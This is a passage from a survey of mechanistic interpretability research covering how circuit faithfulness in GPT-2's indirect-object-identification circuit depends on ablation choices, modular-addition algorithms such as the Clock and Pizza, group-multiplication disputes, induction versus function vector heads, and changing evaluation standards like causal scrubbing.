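The choice of ablation can even determine which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer whose weights come from a compiler instead of training, so they knew its algorithm exactly. At each position in a string, it outputs the share of characters so far that are the letter x. One connection gives an attention head only the position of each character. The connection looks unnecessary when its value is swapped with the value from another string, because positions are the same in every string, but it looks essential when the value is replaced with zero, which destroys the position information.

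Conmy and colleagues had tested three search algorithms on this transformer by comparing their results with the zero-ablation circuit, although the algorithms used or approximated resample ablation. The algorithms seemed to miss connections. Miller and colleagues ran all three on edges and compared the results with the resample-ablation circuit instead. All three recovered it perfectly.

A faithfulness score therefore depends on both the circuit and the test. Some testing choices have a right answer, since a researcher who describes a circuit as edges should test edges. Others depend on the research question. For example, a researcher who also wants the circuit to explain why the model predicts a name should use zero ablation.

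### Strict statistical tests

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three ideals into statistical tests:

- Equivalence: on a random sentence, the circuit should be about as likely to do better than the model as to do worse. Shi and colleagues accepted any probability between 40% and 60%.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the remaining model's performance on a sentence should be unrelated to the full model's.
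- Minimality: removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge that the researchers added at random usually does.

The IOI circuit failed all three tests. Two circuits in compiled transformers passed all three, so a circuit can pass them. Of the four circuits that researchers had found in trained transformers, an induction circuit in a small model did best, passing the tests for independence and minimality.

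The equivalence test is less informative than it sounds because it ignores how much the circuit and the model differ. A circuit that kept 99% of the model's logit difference on every sentence would fail because the model would do better every time, while a circuit with large errors in both directions could pass. Failing the minimality test is easier to interpret, and Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges with little effect on its faithfulness.

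They also found that the circuit, which has only about 3% of GPT-2 small's edges, was significantly more faithful than random subnetworks with 90% of them. This rules out chance, but the test is fairly easy to pass. If 50 edges were all essential, a random subnetwork that kept each edge with a probability of 90% would keep all 50 only 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005).

Removing the circuit also did more damage than removing random subnetworks of the same size. Oddly, it even did more damage than replacing the whole model's activations with those from an altered sentence. The oddity disappeared when the researchers used zero ablation, which sets activations to zero, another sign of how much the replacement value matters.

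### The worst cases

An average can look good even if a circuit fails badly on a few inputs. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, therefore looked for the sentences on which the IOI circuit differs most from the model. They compared the two sets of predictions over the whole vocabulary, using the KL divergence:

divergence = sum over all tokens of p × ln(p / q)

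Here p is the model's probability for a token and q is the circuit's. The divergence is 0 if the predictions are identical. For everything outside the circuit, the researchers substituted activations from a sentence with three different names. In one version the substituted sentence had the same place and object as the original, and in the other these could differ. Each version covered a million pairs of sentences:

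| Substituted sentence | Average divergence | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same place and object | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Any place and object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend the second version by arguing that the circuit's supposed algorithm does not depend on the place or the object. But an unrelated sentence can also add misleading information. In the worst case, the model completed a sentence about Tiffany and Sean with "Tiffany", while the circuit's top answer was "them". "Them" would be a natural ending for the substituted sentence, in which Samuel and Adam go to the garden and Daniel gives a drink to someone.

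The first version is fairer, and it still produced clear failures. One example described Brandon and Rachel having fun at a garden and ended with "Rachel gave a kiss to". The model made "Brandon" about ten times as probable as "Rachel", but the circuit made "Rachel" more than 500 times as probable as "Brandon". The name "Rachel" did not come from the substituted sentence, which was about three other people.

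The researchers noticed that many failures involved romantic objects and suspected that components outside the circuit become active in such sentences. Seven of the ten failures they list for the first version involve a kiss or a necklace. But all ten contain the phrase "had a lot of fun at the", so the wording may matter as much as the object. Zhang and colleagues later showed that the object can influence the answer through heads outside the circuit, although they studied sentences that the model gets wrong.

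These failures are rare, as the 99th percentile shows. They matter most to someone who wants to use the circuit to guarantee the model's behavior.

### Sentences that repeat both names

The three-step algorithm removes any name that occurs twice, so it should fail when both names occur twice. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this by adding a short sentence such as "Mary was happy" to the usual example, just before John gives the drink. In another variant, "Mary" occurs three times, so the model should answer "John" if it suppresses the most frequent name.

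| Times "Mary" occurs | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.29 |
| 3 | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.59 |

The model still predicts "Mary", but with less confidence. The circuit hardly changes, and with three occurrences its logit difference is more than twice the model's. A circuit that carried out the three-step algorithm could not produce this result.

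This result comes from how the circuit is tested. The published circuit includes the duplicate-token heads only at the second "John", because no other name occurs twice in the original sentences. When researchers ablate everything outside the circuit, they also ablate what these heads do at the second "Mary". The circuit then has the information that "John" is repeated but not that "Mary" is too. The S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from "John", so the circuit favors "Mary".

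Nainani and colleagues call this S2 hacking, where S2 stands for the second occurrence of the subject. It is clearest in S-inhibition head 8.6. In the full model, this head attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary". In the circuit, it attends more than twice as much to "John". Two other S-inhibition heads, 7.3 and 7.9, attend mainly to "John" even in the full model, which may be why the model still tends to get the answer right.

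The positions the researchers specify identify which name is the subject. This does no obvious harm on the original sentences, where only the subject occurs twice, but on the new sentences identifying the subject is the hardest part of the task, and the circuit no longer has to do it.

Nainani and colleagues then repeated the path-patching search on the new sentences and found the same 26 heads, with no new ones that mattered much. Adding ten edges, which let the duplicate-token and previous-token heads also work on the second "Mary", lowered the circuit's logit difference from 2.722 to 1.621. The circuit now did the task less well but described the model better, since its logit difference was below the model's 2.118, as it had been on the original sentences. With three occurrences, adding twenty edges gave 0.974, compared with the model's 1.227.

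They conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well because the model reuses all its heads. That is reasonable for the heads, but the published circuit also specifies where each head acts, and that part does not generalise. The enlarged circuits also leave more than a fifth of the logit difference unexplained.

The three-step algorithm also needs a rule for choosing between two repeated names. Nainani and colleagues found that the model does better when "Mary" comes first. Previous-token head 2.2 attends mostly to whichever name came first, so it may help make the choice. They left the details of the mechanism to later work.

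### Circuits found on one kind of sentence and tested on another

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, asked more generally whether a circuit found on one version of a task works on another. For each version, they ran an automated search that selected the 5% of edges that seemed most important, instead of using the 26-head circuit. The versions of IOI changed the order of the names, used the passive voice, added a third person, inserted a clause about Mary, or replaced the names with labels such as "Person X".

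Circuits were tested for transfer between seven pairs of IOI versions in GPT-2 small. A transfer failed if the circuit from one version scored lower on the other version than that version's own circuit did, by more than random variation in the test sentences could explain. In six pairs, the transfer worked in only one direction, and in the seventh it failed in both. In Llama-3.1-8B, one pair transferred both ways, four one way and two neither way. In Qwen2.5-7B, two pairs transferred both ways, four one way and one neither way.

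Rai and colleagues treat failure in both directions as their strongest evidence that the model handles two versions differently. If only one direction works, one mechanism might include the other, or the two might partly overlap.

The threshold allows for variation in the test sentences but not in the search. Even a search on a fresh sample of the same version might select different edges and score lower. GPT-2 small was also right only 61% of the time with three people and 68% with the extra clause, so some of these circuits describe a task that the model does poorly.

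This may not conflict with the reuse that Nainani and colleagues found, because they compared heads, while Rai and colleagues compared how well sets of edges performed. A model could use the same heads in both kinds of sentence but connect them differently.

Rai and colleagues also showed that one circuit can contain two mechanisms. They mixed IOI sentences with lists of names that repeat, where the model has to continue the list. These are the scores for circuits in GPT-2 small, where 1 means that the circuit matches the full model:

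| Circuit found on | Score on IOI | Score on repeated lists |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Repeated lists | −0.47 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.63 | 0.63 |

Neither single-task circuit works well on the other task, but the circuit found on the mixture of tasks does as well on each task as that task's own circuit. Nearly all its edges (98%) also appear in at least one of the single-task circuits. A circuit's good score on a varied set of sentences therefore does not show that the model handles them all the same way. This also applies to the 15 templates of the original IOI study.

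To separate such mixtures, Rai and colleagues grouped sentences by which edges mattered for each one, without using task labels. Every group contained sentences from only one task. Within a single task, the method separated the pairs of versions that had failed to transfer in both directions, but it was not consistently better than random grouping for the other pairs.

### A larger model and a second task

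Merullo and colleagues had already reproduced the IOI circuit in 2023 in GPT-2 medium, which has about three times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. The larger network has different heads, so the result concerns the heads' roles and how they work together.

Merullo and colleagues also studied a task in which the model reads a list of coloured objects and then names the colour of one of them. The circuits for this task and IOI shared about 78% of their attention heads. GPT-2 medium was only 49.6% accurate on the colour task, but accuracy rose to 93.7% when they adjusted four heads to make the circuit behave more as it does on IOI.

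The intervention is stronger evidence than the overlap, because a model can use the same heads for different purposes in two tasks. The researchers used what they knew about IOI to correct most of the model's errors on a different task. Their success supports the general account of what the heads do, even though the exact list of heads and edges depends on the test and sentences used.

### Three heads in one model and two in others

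*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture. Stanford researchers had trained the five with the same recipe but different random seeds, which set the initial weights and other random choices in training. Each of the six models preferred the right name on 98.9% to 99.8% of prompts.

The test uses two sentences that differ only in which name occurs again. One calls for "Mary" and the other for "John". The researchers run the model on the "Mary" sentence but replace the outputs of some heads at the last word with their outputs on the "John" sentence. The intervention succeeds if the model then prefers "John". They looked for the smallest set of heads that succeeds more than 90% of the time:

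| Model | Best single head | Best pair | Best three heads | Heads needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 7.2% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 |
| Seed 21 | 42.3% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 37.5% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 |
| Seed 81 | 47.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 31.4% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 |
| Seed 777 | 29.0% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 |

The count of three does not contradict the 26 heads of the published circuit, because reversing the model's answer can take fewer heads than producing it. Suppose a signal passes from head A to head B to head C, and the model needs all three. Changing B's output alone can reverse the answer, because C then processes the changed signal as usual, but a circuit that works by itself must include all three heads.

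In the IOI circuit, the previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads act before the last word, so a swap at the last word cannot include their outputs. The name movers do act there, but they respond to whatever signal they receive. The three heads that He and colleagues found in GPT-2 small (7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) are among the four S-inhibition heads. The result therefore fits the original account, in which these heads determine which name the name movers avoid.

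In each retrained model, the successful pair is one head in layer 8 and one in layer 9 or 10. In GPT-2 small, layer 8 contains S-inhibition heads, and layers 9 and 10 contain name movers. The retrained models may therefore split the task among their heads differently from GPT-2 small, but the swap does not show what each head does.

The count can exaggerate small differences because it depends on a threshold. If the threshold is 95% instead of 90%, GPT-2 small needs four of the examined heads, two of the retrained models need three, and the other three still need two. In one model, the best pair's success rate moved between 93.7% and 96.3% over the second half of training, so the count at the 95% threshold went from two to three and back. The gap between the best pair in GPT-2 small, at 46.6%, and those in the other models, at 90.5% or more, is much larger. The random seed alone may not explain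 it, since the five models also differ from GPT-2 small in their training data and in how they scale attention scores.

### What a finite number of trials can certify

A success rate of 90.5% is barely above the 90% threshold, and researchers usually estimate such rates from a limited number of prompts. This led He and colleagues to ask how many trials it takes to certify a claim about a mechanism while keeping the chance of certifying a false claim to at most 5%.

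Their answer depends on how easily the experiment can tell the real mechanism from the most similar one that would make the claim false. If both would produce exactly the same data, no number of trials is enough. An experiment that records only the models' answers can have this problem, since networks with the same answers can work differently inside. For the claim that some small set of heads succeeds more often than a threshold τ, the amount of information per trial is:

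D = p ln(p/τ) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − τ))

Here p is the true success rate of the best set. A method that is sure to certify a true claim needs, on average, at least this many trials:

minimum = ln(1/0.05) / D ≈ 3 / D

For the best pair in the seed 81 model, p is 0.975 and D is about 0.043, which gives a minimum of about 70 trials. For the three heads in GPT-2 small, p is 0.905 and D is about 0.00014, which gives a minimum of roughly 20,000 trials. The researchers' method needed more, with medians of 391 and 93,916 trials respectively. Near the threshold, halving the gap between p and τ roughly quadruples the number of trials needed to certify the claim.

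Researchers usually test every candidate set on the same batch of prompts and report any that exceeds the threshold. This approach accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. The certification method accepted no false claims in 3,600 simulated tests on the six language models.

The guarantee covers random variation in the prompts, but not the choices Miller and colleagues describe. The IOI claims concern swaps at the last word in sentences from twelve templates. A different intervention or kind of sentence would require a new certificate, and none of the certificates shows what the heads compute.

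He and colleagues also applied the method to seven newer models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. They wrote down each claim and its expected cost before testing it, and certified 220 of 223 claims about IOI and two other tasks. The cost was within the predicted range for 89% of the certified claims.

Showing that a set of heads is enough took far fewer trials than showing that no smaller set is enough. In SmolLM2-360M, a small model with 480 attention heads, it took 216 trials to certify that three heads are enough for IOI. Certifying that two are not enough required testing all 114,960 pairs, which took 233,210 trials.

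## Modular addition and induction heads, 2022 to 2026

A network that adds two numbers modulo 113 has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, so researchers can test every one, which they cannot do with sentences. This made modular addition one of the field's best chances to explain a network completely. Induction heads became a landmark because the mechanism is simple and seemed to explain much of what language models of every size do.

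### Adding numbers as angles

Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the number pairs. It first memorised those pairs and began to answer the others correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a delayed improvement called grokking. By then the network was representing numbers as angles.

A clock face shows how this works for addition modulo 12, where each number is worth 30°. To add 10 and 5, the network starts with the cosine and sine of their angles:

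- 10 is at 300°, which gives (0.50, −0.87).
- 5 is at 150°, which gives (−0.87, 0.50).

Two trigonometric identities then give the cosine and sine of the combined angle:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y = (0.50)(−0.87) − (−0.87)(0.50) = 0

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y = (−0.87)(−0.87) + (0.50)(0.50) ≈ 1

The angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90°, or 3 o'clock. This matches 10 + 5 = 15, which is 3 modulo 12. The calculation doesn't need to subtract 12, because a full turn returns to the same angle.

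Each possible answer c then gets a score of cos(90° − 30° × c). The right answer, 3, scores 1, but 2 and 4 both score 0.87. With 113 numbers on the circle, the closest wrong answers would score 0.998. The network widens the gap between right and wrong answers by adding up scores from several circles with different step sizes. If a second circle has a step of 150°, 2 and 4 score −0.87 on it, which cancels their score on the first. Over both circles, the right answer scores 2 and no wrong answer scores more than 1.

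The network that Nanda and colleagues studied uses five such circles:

score(c) = sum over k of αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

This formula explained 95% of the variance in the network's logits. Replacing the network's logits with the formula's reduced the test loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the remaining 5% was mostly noise. Deleting any of the five frequencies from the logits clearly hurt performance, while deleting any other frequency did not.

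Nanda and colleagues showed that the right trigonometric functions appear in the MLP layer, but *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) objects that they did not explain how the layer computes them. The trigonometric identities require multiplication, which a ReLU neuron cannot do directly. The paper proposes that the layer performs numerical integration, in which each neuron supplies a thin slice of the area under a curve and the slices add up to approximately the required function. Nanda and colleagues' claim to have "fully" reverse-engineered the algorithm was therefore too strong, although the new account completes theirs rather than replacing it.

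### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two one-layer transformers to add modulo 59, one with normal attention and one with attention fixed to weight all positions equally. Both networks arranged the numbers in circles, but only the one with normal attention added angles, a method they call the Clock. The other used a method they call the Pizza, which takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle.

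On the 12-hour clock face, these three pairs all add up to 3:

| Pair | Angles | Direction of midpoint | Distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 2 | 30° and 60° | 45° | 0.97 |
| 9 + 6 | 270° and 180° | 225° | 0.71 |
| 10 + 5 | 300° and 150° | 225° | 0.26 |

The directions 45° and 225° lie on the same line through the centre, and each sum has its own line, so the line identifies the answer. The method works badly when the midpoint is near the centre. It cannot distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8 at all, because both midpoints are exactly at the centre. The two methods therefore predict different scores (w is the angle per number):

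Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle at a time in the network with fixed attention. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the network's logits, and the Clock formula about 75%. With a single circle, the network's accuracy was only 32.8%, and it fell to zero at particular differences between a and b, as the Pizza formula predicts. Using three circles raised accuracy to 91.4%, because each circle fails at different values of a − b.

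The Pizza needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons produce easily, while attention can perform the multiplication that the Clock needs. When the researchers varied the strength of attention, networks with weak attention learned the Pizza and those with strong attention learned the Clock. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the Clock.

Many networks learned neither. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy had circular arrangements of numbers, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Others placed the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, which the researchers did not explain. These shares are weak evidence about ordinary transformers, because the researchers chose the strength of attention at random and set a strict threshold for counting an arrangement as circular. Still, they make it harder to accept Nanda and colleagues'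 statement that their results were broadly consistent for networks of other depths.

The original Clock finding was correct, since Zhong and colleagues found the same algorithm in a similar transformer. The Clock is one of several solutions to modular addition, and a small change to the network can determine which one it learns.

### Attempts to reunite them

Some later papers argue that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of the same algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) compares both to the Chinese remainder theorem, under which a few remainders can identify a number. For example, 8 is the only whole number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5.

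A network adding modulo 59 cannot use exact remainders, because 59 is prime. But a neuron with frequency 15 repeats every 59/15 ≈ 3.93 numbers, so it responds to roughly every fourth number. Each group of neurons with the same frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the right answer is the number that appears in every set. The paper shows this pattern in one of Zhong and colleagues' Pizza networks and in a Clock network.

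*Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* reports that both architectures have Pizza-like neurons in the first layer and Clock-like interactions later on. It concludes that this "restores the universality hypothesis in this setting".

The common description is useful, but it leaves out a measurable difference. The Pizza's extra factor predicts which sums a network will get wrong after losing some of its circles, and the remainder account does not. Whether the Pizza counts as a separate algorithm depends on how much detail the definition of an algorithm includes. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* notes that the field has no precise definition of a valid interpretation, and proposes treating two interpretations as equivalent if all their possible implementations are equivalent.

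Networks may not even need smooth waves to do modular addition. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that idealised networks built from square waves also reach perfect accuracy as their width grows without limit.

Language models can do modular addition differently. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B does ordinary addition and then converts the sum to a month. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes this method as a "truly general and reliable algorithm". The method is general, since the model also uses it for weekdays and hours, but its reliability is doubtful, because a closely related model, Llama 3 8B, got many of Engels and colleagues' weekday questions wrong.

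### The dispute over group multiplication

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of operations that one can combine and undo. Another is the 120 ways to shuffle five cards, where one shuffle followed by another always equals a third. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks to predict the third shuffle from the first two, and proposed that one algorithm works for every group.

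The algorithm relies on representations, which assign each operation g a matrix ρ(g) so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining operations:

ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab), and then score(c) = trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹)

The trace is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal, and here it is largest when c is the right answer. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the Clock's formula. In the card-shuffling network, two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and using only this part of the logits reduced the loss by 70%. Networks from other training runs used different representations, so Chughtai and colleagues concluded that networks share the general algorithm but not the particular circuits.

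In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same architecture and found instead that the neurons sort shuffles into classes called cosets. One coset, for example, contains all the shuffles that move the card in place 1 to place 5.

A neuron can test for this class by comparing two places. The first shuffle moves the card in place 1 to some place i, and the second moves the card in place j to place 5, so the original card ends up in place 5 only if i = j. Each place is assigned a different number from 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The neuron receives the number for i and the negative of the number for j, so its total is zero only if i = j. Together, 25 such tests, one for each pair of starting and final places, identify the combined shuffle.

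ReLU sets negative totals to zero, so a single neuron fails to detect half of the mismatches, and a second neuron with opposite signs must detect the rest. If this account is right, replacing ReLU with the absolute value should improve the network. In 128 trained networks, the replacement cut the average loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. Stander and colleagues say that the matrix account does not predict this improvement.

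They found no sign of matrix multiplication in the weights, except for the simplest representation, which records only whether a permutation is even or odd. They also proved that a network that counts shared cosets can produce logits that correlate with the predicted traces, so the logits cannot show whether a network multiplies matrices or counts cosets.

In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2025) found structure that both earlier accounts had missed and tested their explanation with a compact proof. Trying all 14,400 pairs of shuffles (120 × 120) gives a network's exact accuracy but requires no understanding of the network. A compact proof guarantees a minimum accuracy with less computation, which it can do only by relying on an explanation of how the network works. Wu and colleagues produced such proofs for a large fraction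 of the networks, but the earlier explanations alone gave them no useful guarantee.

This counts against the claim by Stander and colleagues that they had "completely" reverse-engineered the networks, but it does not show that the earlier explanations were false. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) found that small, patternless errors can ruin a proof, because the proof must assume that the errors add up in the worst possible way.

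Work from 2026 gives the representation account some support. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that, in an idealised version of training, each neuron almost surely settles on a single irreducible representation, one that does not split into smaller ones. *How a network learns a finite group*, a forum post that tested the two accounts on a one-layer transformer, found no advantage for cosets. The representations that Chughtai and colleagues found are real, but their account of what the neurons do with them remains unproven, because neither result shows a network multiplying matrices, which was the disputed step.

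### How an induction head copies

An induction head continues a pattern from earlier in the text. Olsson and colleagues use the opening of a Harry Potter novel, in which the name "Dursleys" occurs several times and ends with the tokens "urs" and "leys". When the model reaches a later "urs", two heads work together:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head has recorded at each position which token came before it. At the first "leys", it recorded "urs".
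2. At the new "urs", the induction head looks for a position with the record "urs" and finds "leys".
3. It copies "leys" to the output, which raises that token's logit.

The same rule causes predictable mistakes. "Mrs Dursley" appears twice in the text before the first "Mrs Potter", and the model became worse at predicting "Potter" there once it had formed induction heads.

Later work has not overturned this mechanism, and the IOI circuit contains four induction heads, although they do a different job there. The dispute concerns how much of in-context learning such heads explain. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th. They graded their evidence that induction heads account for most of it by type of model:

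| Models | Main evidence | Grade for "most" |
|---|---|---|
| Small, attention only | Ablating the heads removes almost all in-context learning | Strong, causal |
| Small, with MLP layers | Ablating the heads greatly reduces it | Medium, causal |
| Large | The heads and in-context learning appear together in training | Medium, correlational |

A one-layer transformer cannot form induction heads, because the mechanism needs two heads in sequence, and such models show little in-context learning. The group also changed the attention step so that each position's key could include information from the previous token, which made the first head unnecessary. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper ones developed it earlier than usual. This is good evidence that induction is enough to produce the improvement, but not that large models rely on induction.

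Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for the largest models, which had up to 13 billion parameters. Early in training, in-context learning rose abruptly from under 0.15 to about 0.4 units of loss, and induction heads formed in the same period. A difference of 0.4 means the model gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. The group pointed out that models might learn to combine layers in general at this time, which would produce induction heads and other mechanisms together.

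"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (2022) also describes induction heads in a 40-layer model that did more than copy. One matched words across English, French and German, and another put about 65% of its attention on earlier examples of the right category. These cases make the broad claim plausible, but a few selected heads cannot show what share of in-context learning induction heads perform.

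### Function vector heads

Many researchers use "in-context learning" more narrowly, to mean the ability to pick up a task from a few examples. Given "tall: short, old: young, awake:", a model should answer "asleep". *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* found that a few attention heads carry a compact representation of the task, called a function vector. Adding this vector to the model's activations can make the model perform the task without examples. Even a crude version, the average activation at layer 12 of the model GPT-J, produced correct antonyms 24.3% of the time.

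Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared function vector heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find function vector heads, they shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer showed the task. They inserted each head's average output from correct prompts and measured how much more likely this made the right answer. To find induction heads, they measured each head's attention on repeated sequences of random tokens.

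The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function vector score did not overlap in seven models, and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the other five. But the two scores were correlated. Function vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90% to 95% of all heads, and induction heads typically ranked as high on function vector scores.

This correlation can make ablation results misleading. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) removed the 1% or 3% of heads with the strongest induction pattern, which reduced performance on tasks with examples by up to about 32%. Yin and Steinhardt also found that removing top induction heads did more harm than removing random ones, but some of the top induction heads were also function vector heads.

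They therefore repeated the test, but when removing induction heads or function vector heads, they spared the top 2% of the other type. They mean-ablated between 1% and 20% of heads and tested the models on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads did about as little harm as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads still greatly reduced accuracy, and the gap grew with model size. In the smallest model, the two types mattered about equally.

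The ranking reversed under the measure that Olsson and colleagues had used. In models with at least 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens more than removing function vector heads did, though by a smaller margin in larger models. Much of the apparent contradiction therefore comes from two meanings of "in-context learning". Olsson and colleagues had defined theirs explicitly, but people who cited their result as evidence about learning from examples gave induction heads too much credit.

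The original claim is also doubtful when judged by its own measure, the difference in loss. In the smallest models that Yin and Steinhardt tested, neither induction heads nor function vector heads affected this difference much more than random heads did. Those models have MLP layers, while the strongest causal evidence from 2022 came from small models without them. In the larger models, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads, but the comparison does not show that induction heads account for most of the improvement.

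The comparison on tasks with examples gives function vector heads an advantage, because Yin and Steinhardt selected them for helping models give right answers on such tasks but selected induction heads for their attention to random tokens. They used separate tasks for selecting and testing the heads, which rules out simple overfitting but does not remove this advantage. Leaving heads that do both intact also makes it impossible to tell which of their two functions matters.

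Function vector heads are also an incomplete explanation. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) divides them into writers, which support the task, and cancellers, which work against it, like the negative name movers in the IOI circuit. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue) separates recognising which answers are possible from learning which answer goes with which input, and looks for the heads involved in each.

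Induction heads may still matter for how models acquire the ability to learn from examples in the prompt. In the Pythia models, they appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, when accuracy on tasks with such examples also began to rise. Function vector heads appeared around step 16,000. Many of them had started out as induction heads, but Yin and Steinhardt saw no heads change in the opposite direction. They suggest that the simpler induction mechanism may help the model learn the more complex function vector mechanism, and propose testing this by removing induction heads during training.

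## How the accepted tests changed, 2020 to 2026

In 2020 researchers had no agreed way to tell a good explanation of a network from a bad one. Olah and colleagues compared their field to what the historian Thomas Kuhn called a science without a paradigm, whose members disagree about what to study, how to study it and how to judge the results. Some researchers wanted a benchmark to score interpretability methods, while others wanted user studies to measure whether explanations help people. Olah and colleagues preferred the standard of natural science, in which a researcher makes empirical claims about one network and others try to refute them.

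### Careful observation as evidence

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" (2020) proposed starting with parts of a network small enough to check thoroughly, because true statements about a whole network are very hard to establish. It answered the worry that such work was too qualitative with the history of the microscope. Microscopes attracted little scientific interest for about fifty years, until Robert Hooke published drawings of what he had seen through one, including the first picture of a cell. The discovery of cells was qualitative and still changed biology. This example shows that qualitative findings can matter, but it doesn't provide a way to tell a discovery from a mistake.

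Olah and colleagues relied on agreement between methods. They gave seven arguments for the curve detectors, from optimised images to a hand-built copy, and offered them as a general toolkit that seemed to meet the standards of neuroscience. But several of the seven took too much work for complex features such as dog heads. For those, they considered optimised images and strongly activating photographs together "already quite a strong argument". For most neurons, researchers never gathered more evidence than this, and later work undermined both kinds. A study of a language model showed how misleading the most strongly activating examples can be, and Geirhos and colleagues later showed how little an optimised image guarantees.

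### The illusion in BERT

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, collected the sentences that most activated single neurons in the last layer of BERT, a language model from 2018. Neuron 221's top examples from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Its top examples from Wikipedia began with dates and described historical events, and those from novels described people taking objects out of pockets and bags. Anyone who had used only one of these collections would have found a clear but incorrect meaning for the neuron.

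Pairs of annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top examples for neurons, compared with 14% of the random sets. But they also found one in 82% of the sets for random directions, which are not expected to have a special role in the network. Across four collections of text, each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns.

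Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to geometry. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the most extreme sentences in almost any direction tend to be neighbours and resemble one another. Each collection also occupies its own region, so the extreme sentences differ from one collection to the next. A few directions did track the same words in all four collections, but looking at top examples is a poor way to find them.

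The study recommends testing every label on several datasets, so that a quirk of the data isn't mistaken for a property of the neuron. Researchers have only partly adopted this. Some now score labels on randomly chosen text, but Haklay and colleagues still found a doubtful label in 2026. An earlier study of indirect object identification in Pythia-160M had called head 2.6 a previous-token head, but on 150 ordinary texts the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. The comparison with random directions has been at least as useful, since a similar control later showed that sparse autoencoders score well even on networks with random weights.

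### Causal scrubbing

By 2022, many researchers were testing explanations by ablation, but each team chose its own ablations. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) derives the test from the explanation. If an explanation implies that two activations are interchangeable, swapping them should not change the network's performance. The method makes all such swaps at once.

Suppose a network receives three numbers and should answer "true" if the first or the second is greater than 3. According to the explanation, part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the two results, and part C is irrelevant. To test this on the input (5, 6, 7), for which the right answer is "true":

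1. Pick a random input for which D should also give "true", such as (8, 0, 4). Here A's check succeeds and B's fails.
2. For A, pick a random input that also passes A's check, such as (4, 9, 1). Give A the 4, but take its second and third numbers from random inputs.
3. For B, pick a random input that also fails B's check, such as (7, 2, 5). Give B the 2, and take its other numbers from random inputs.
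4. Take C's output from any input.
5. Let D combine these outputs, and see whether the network still answers "true".

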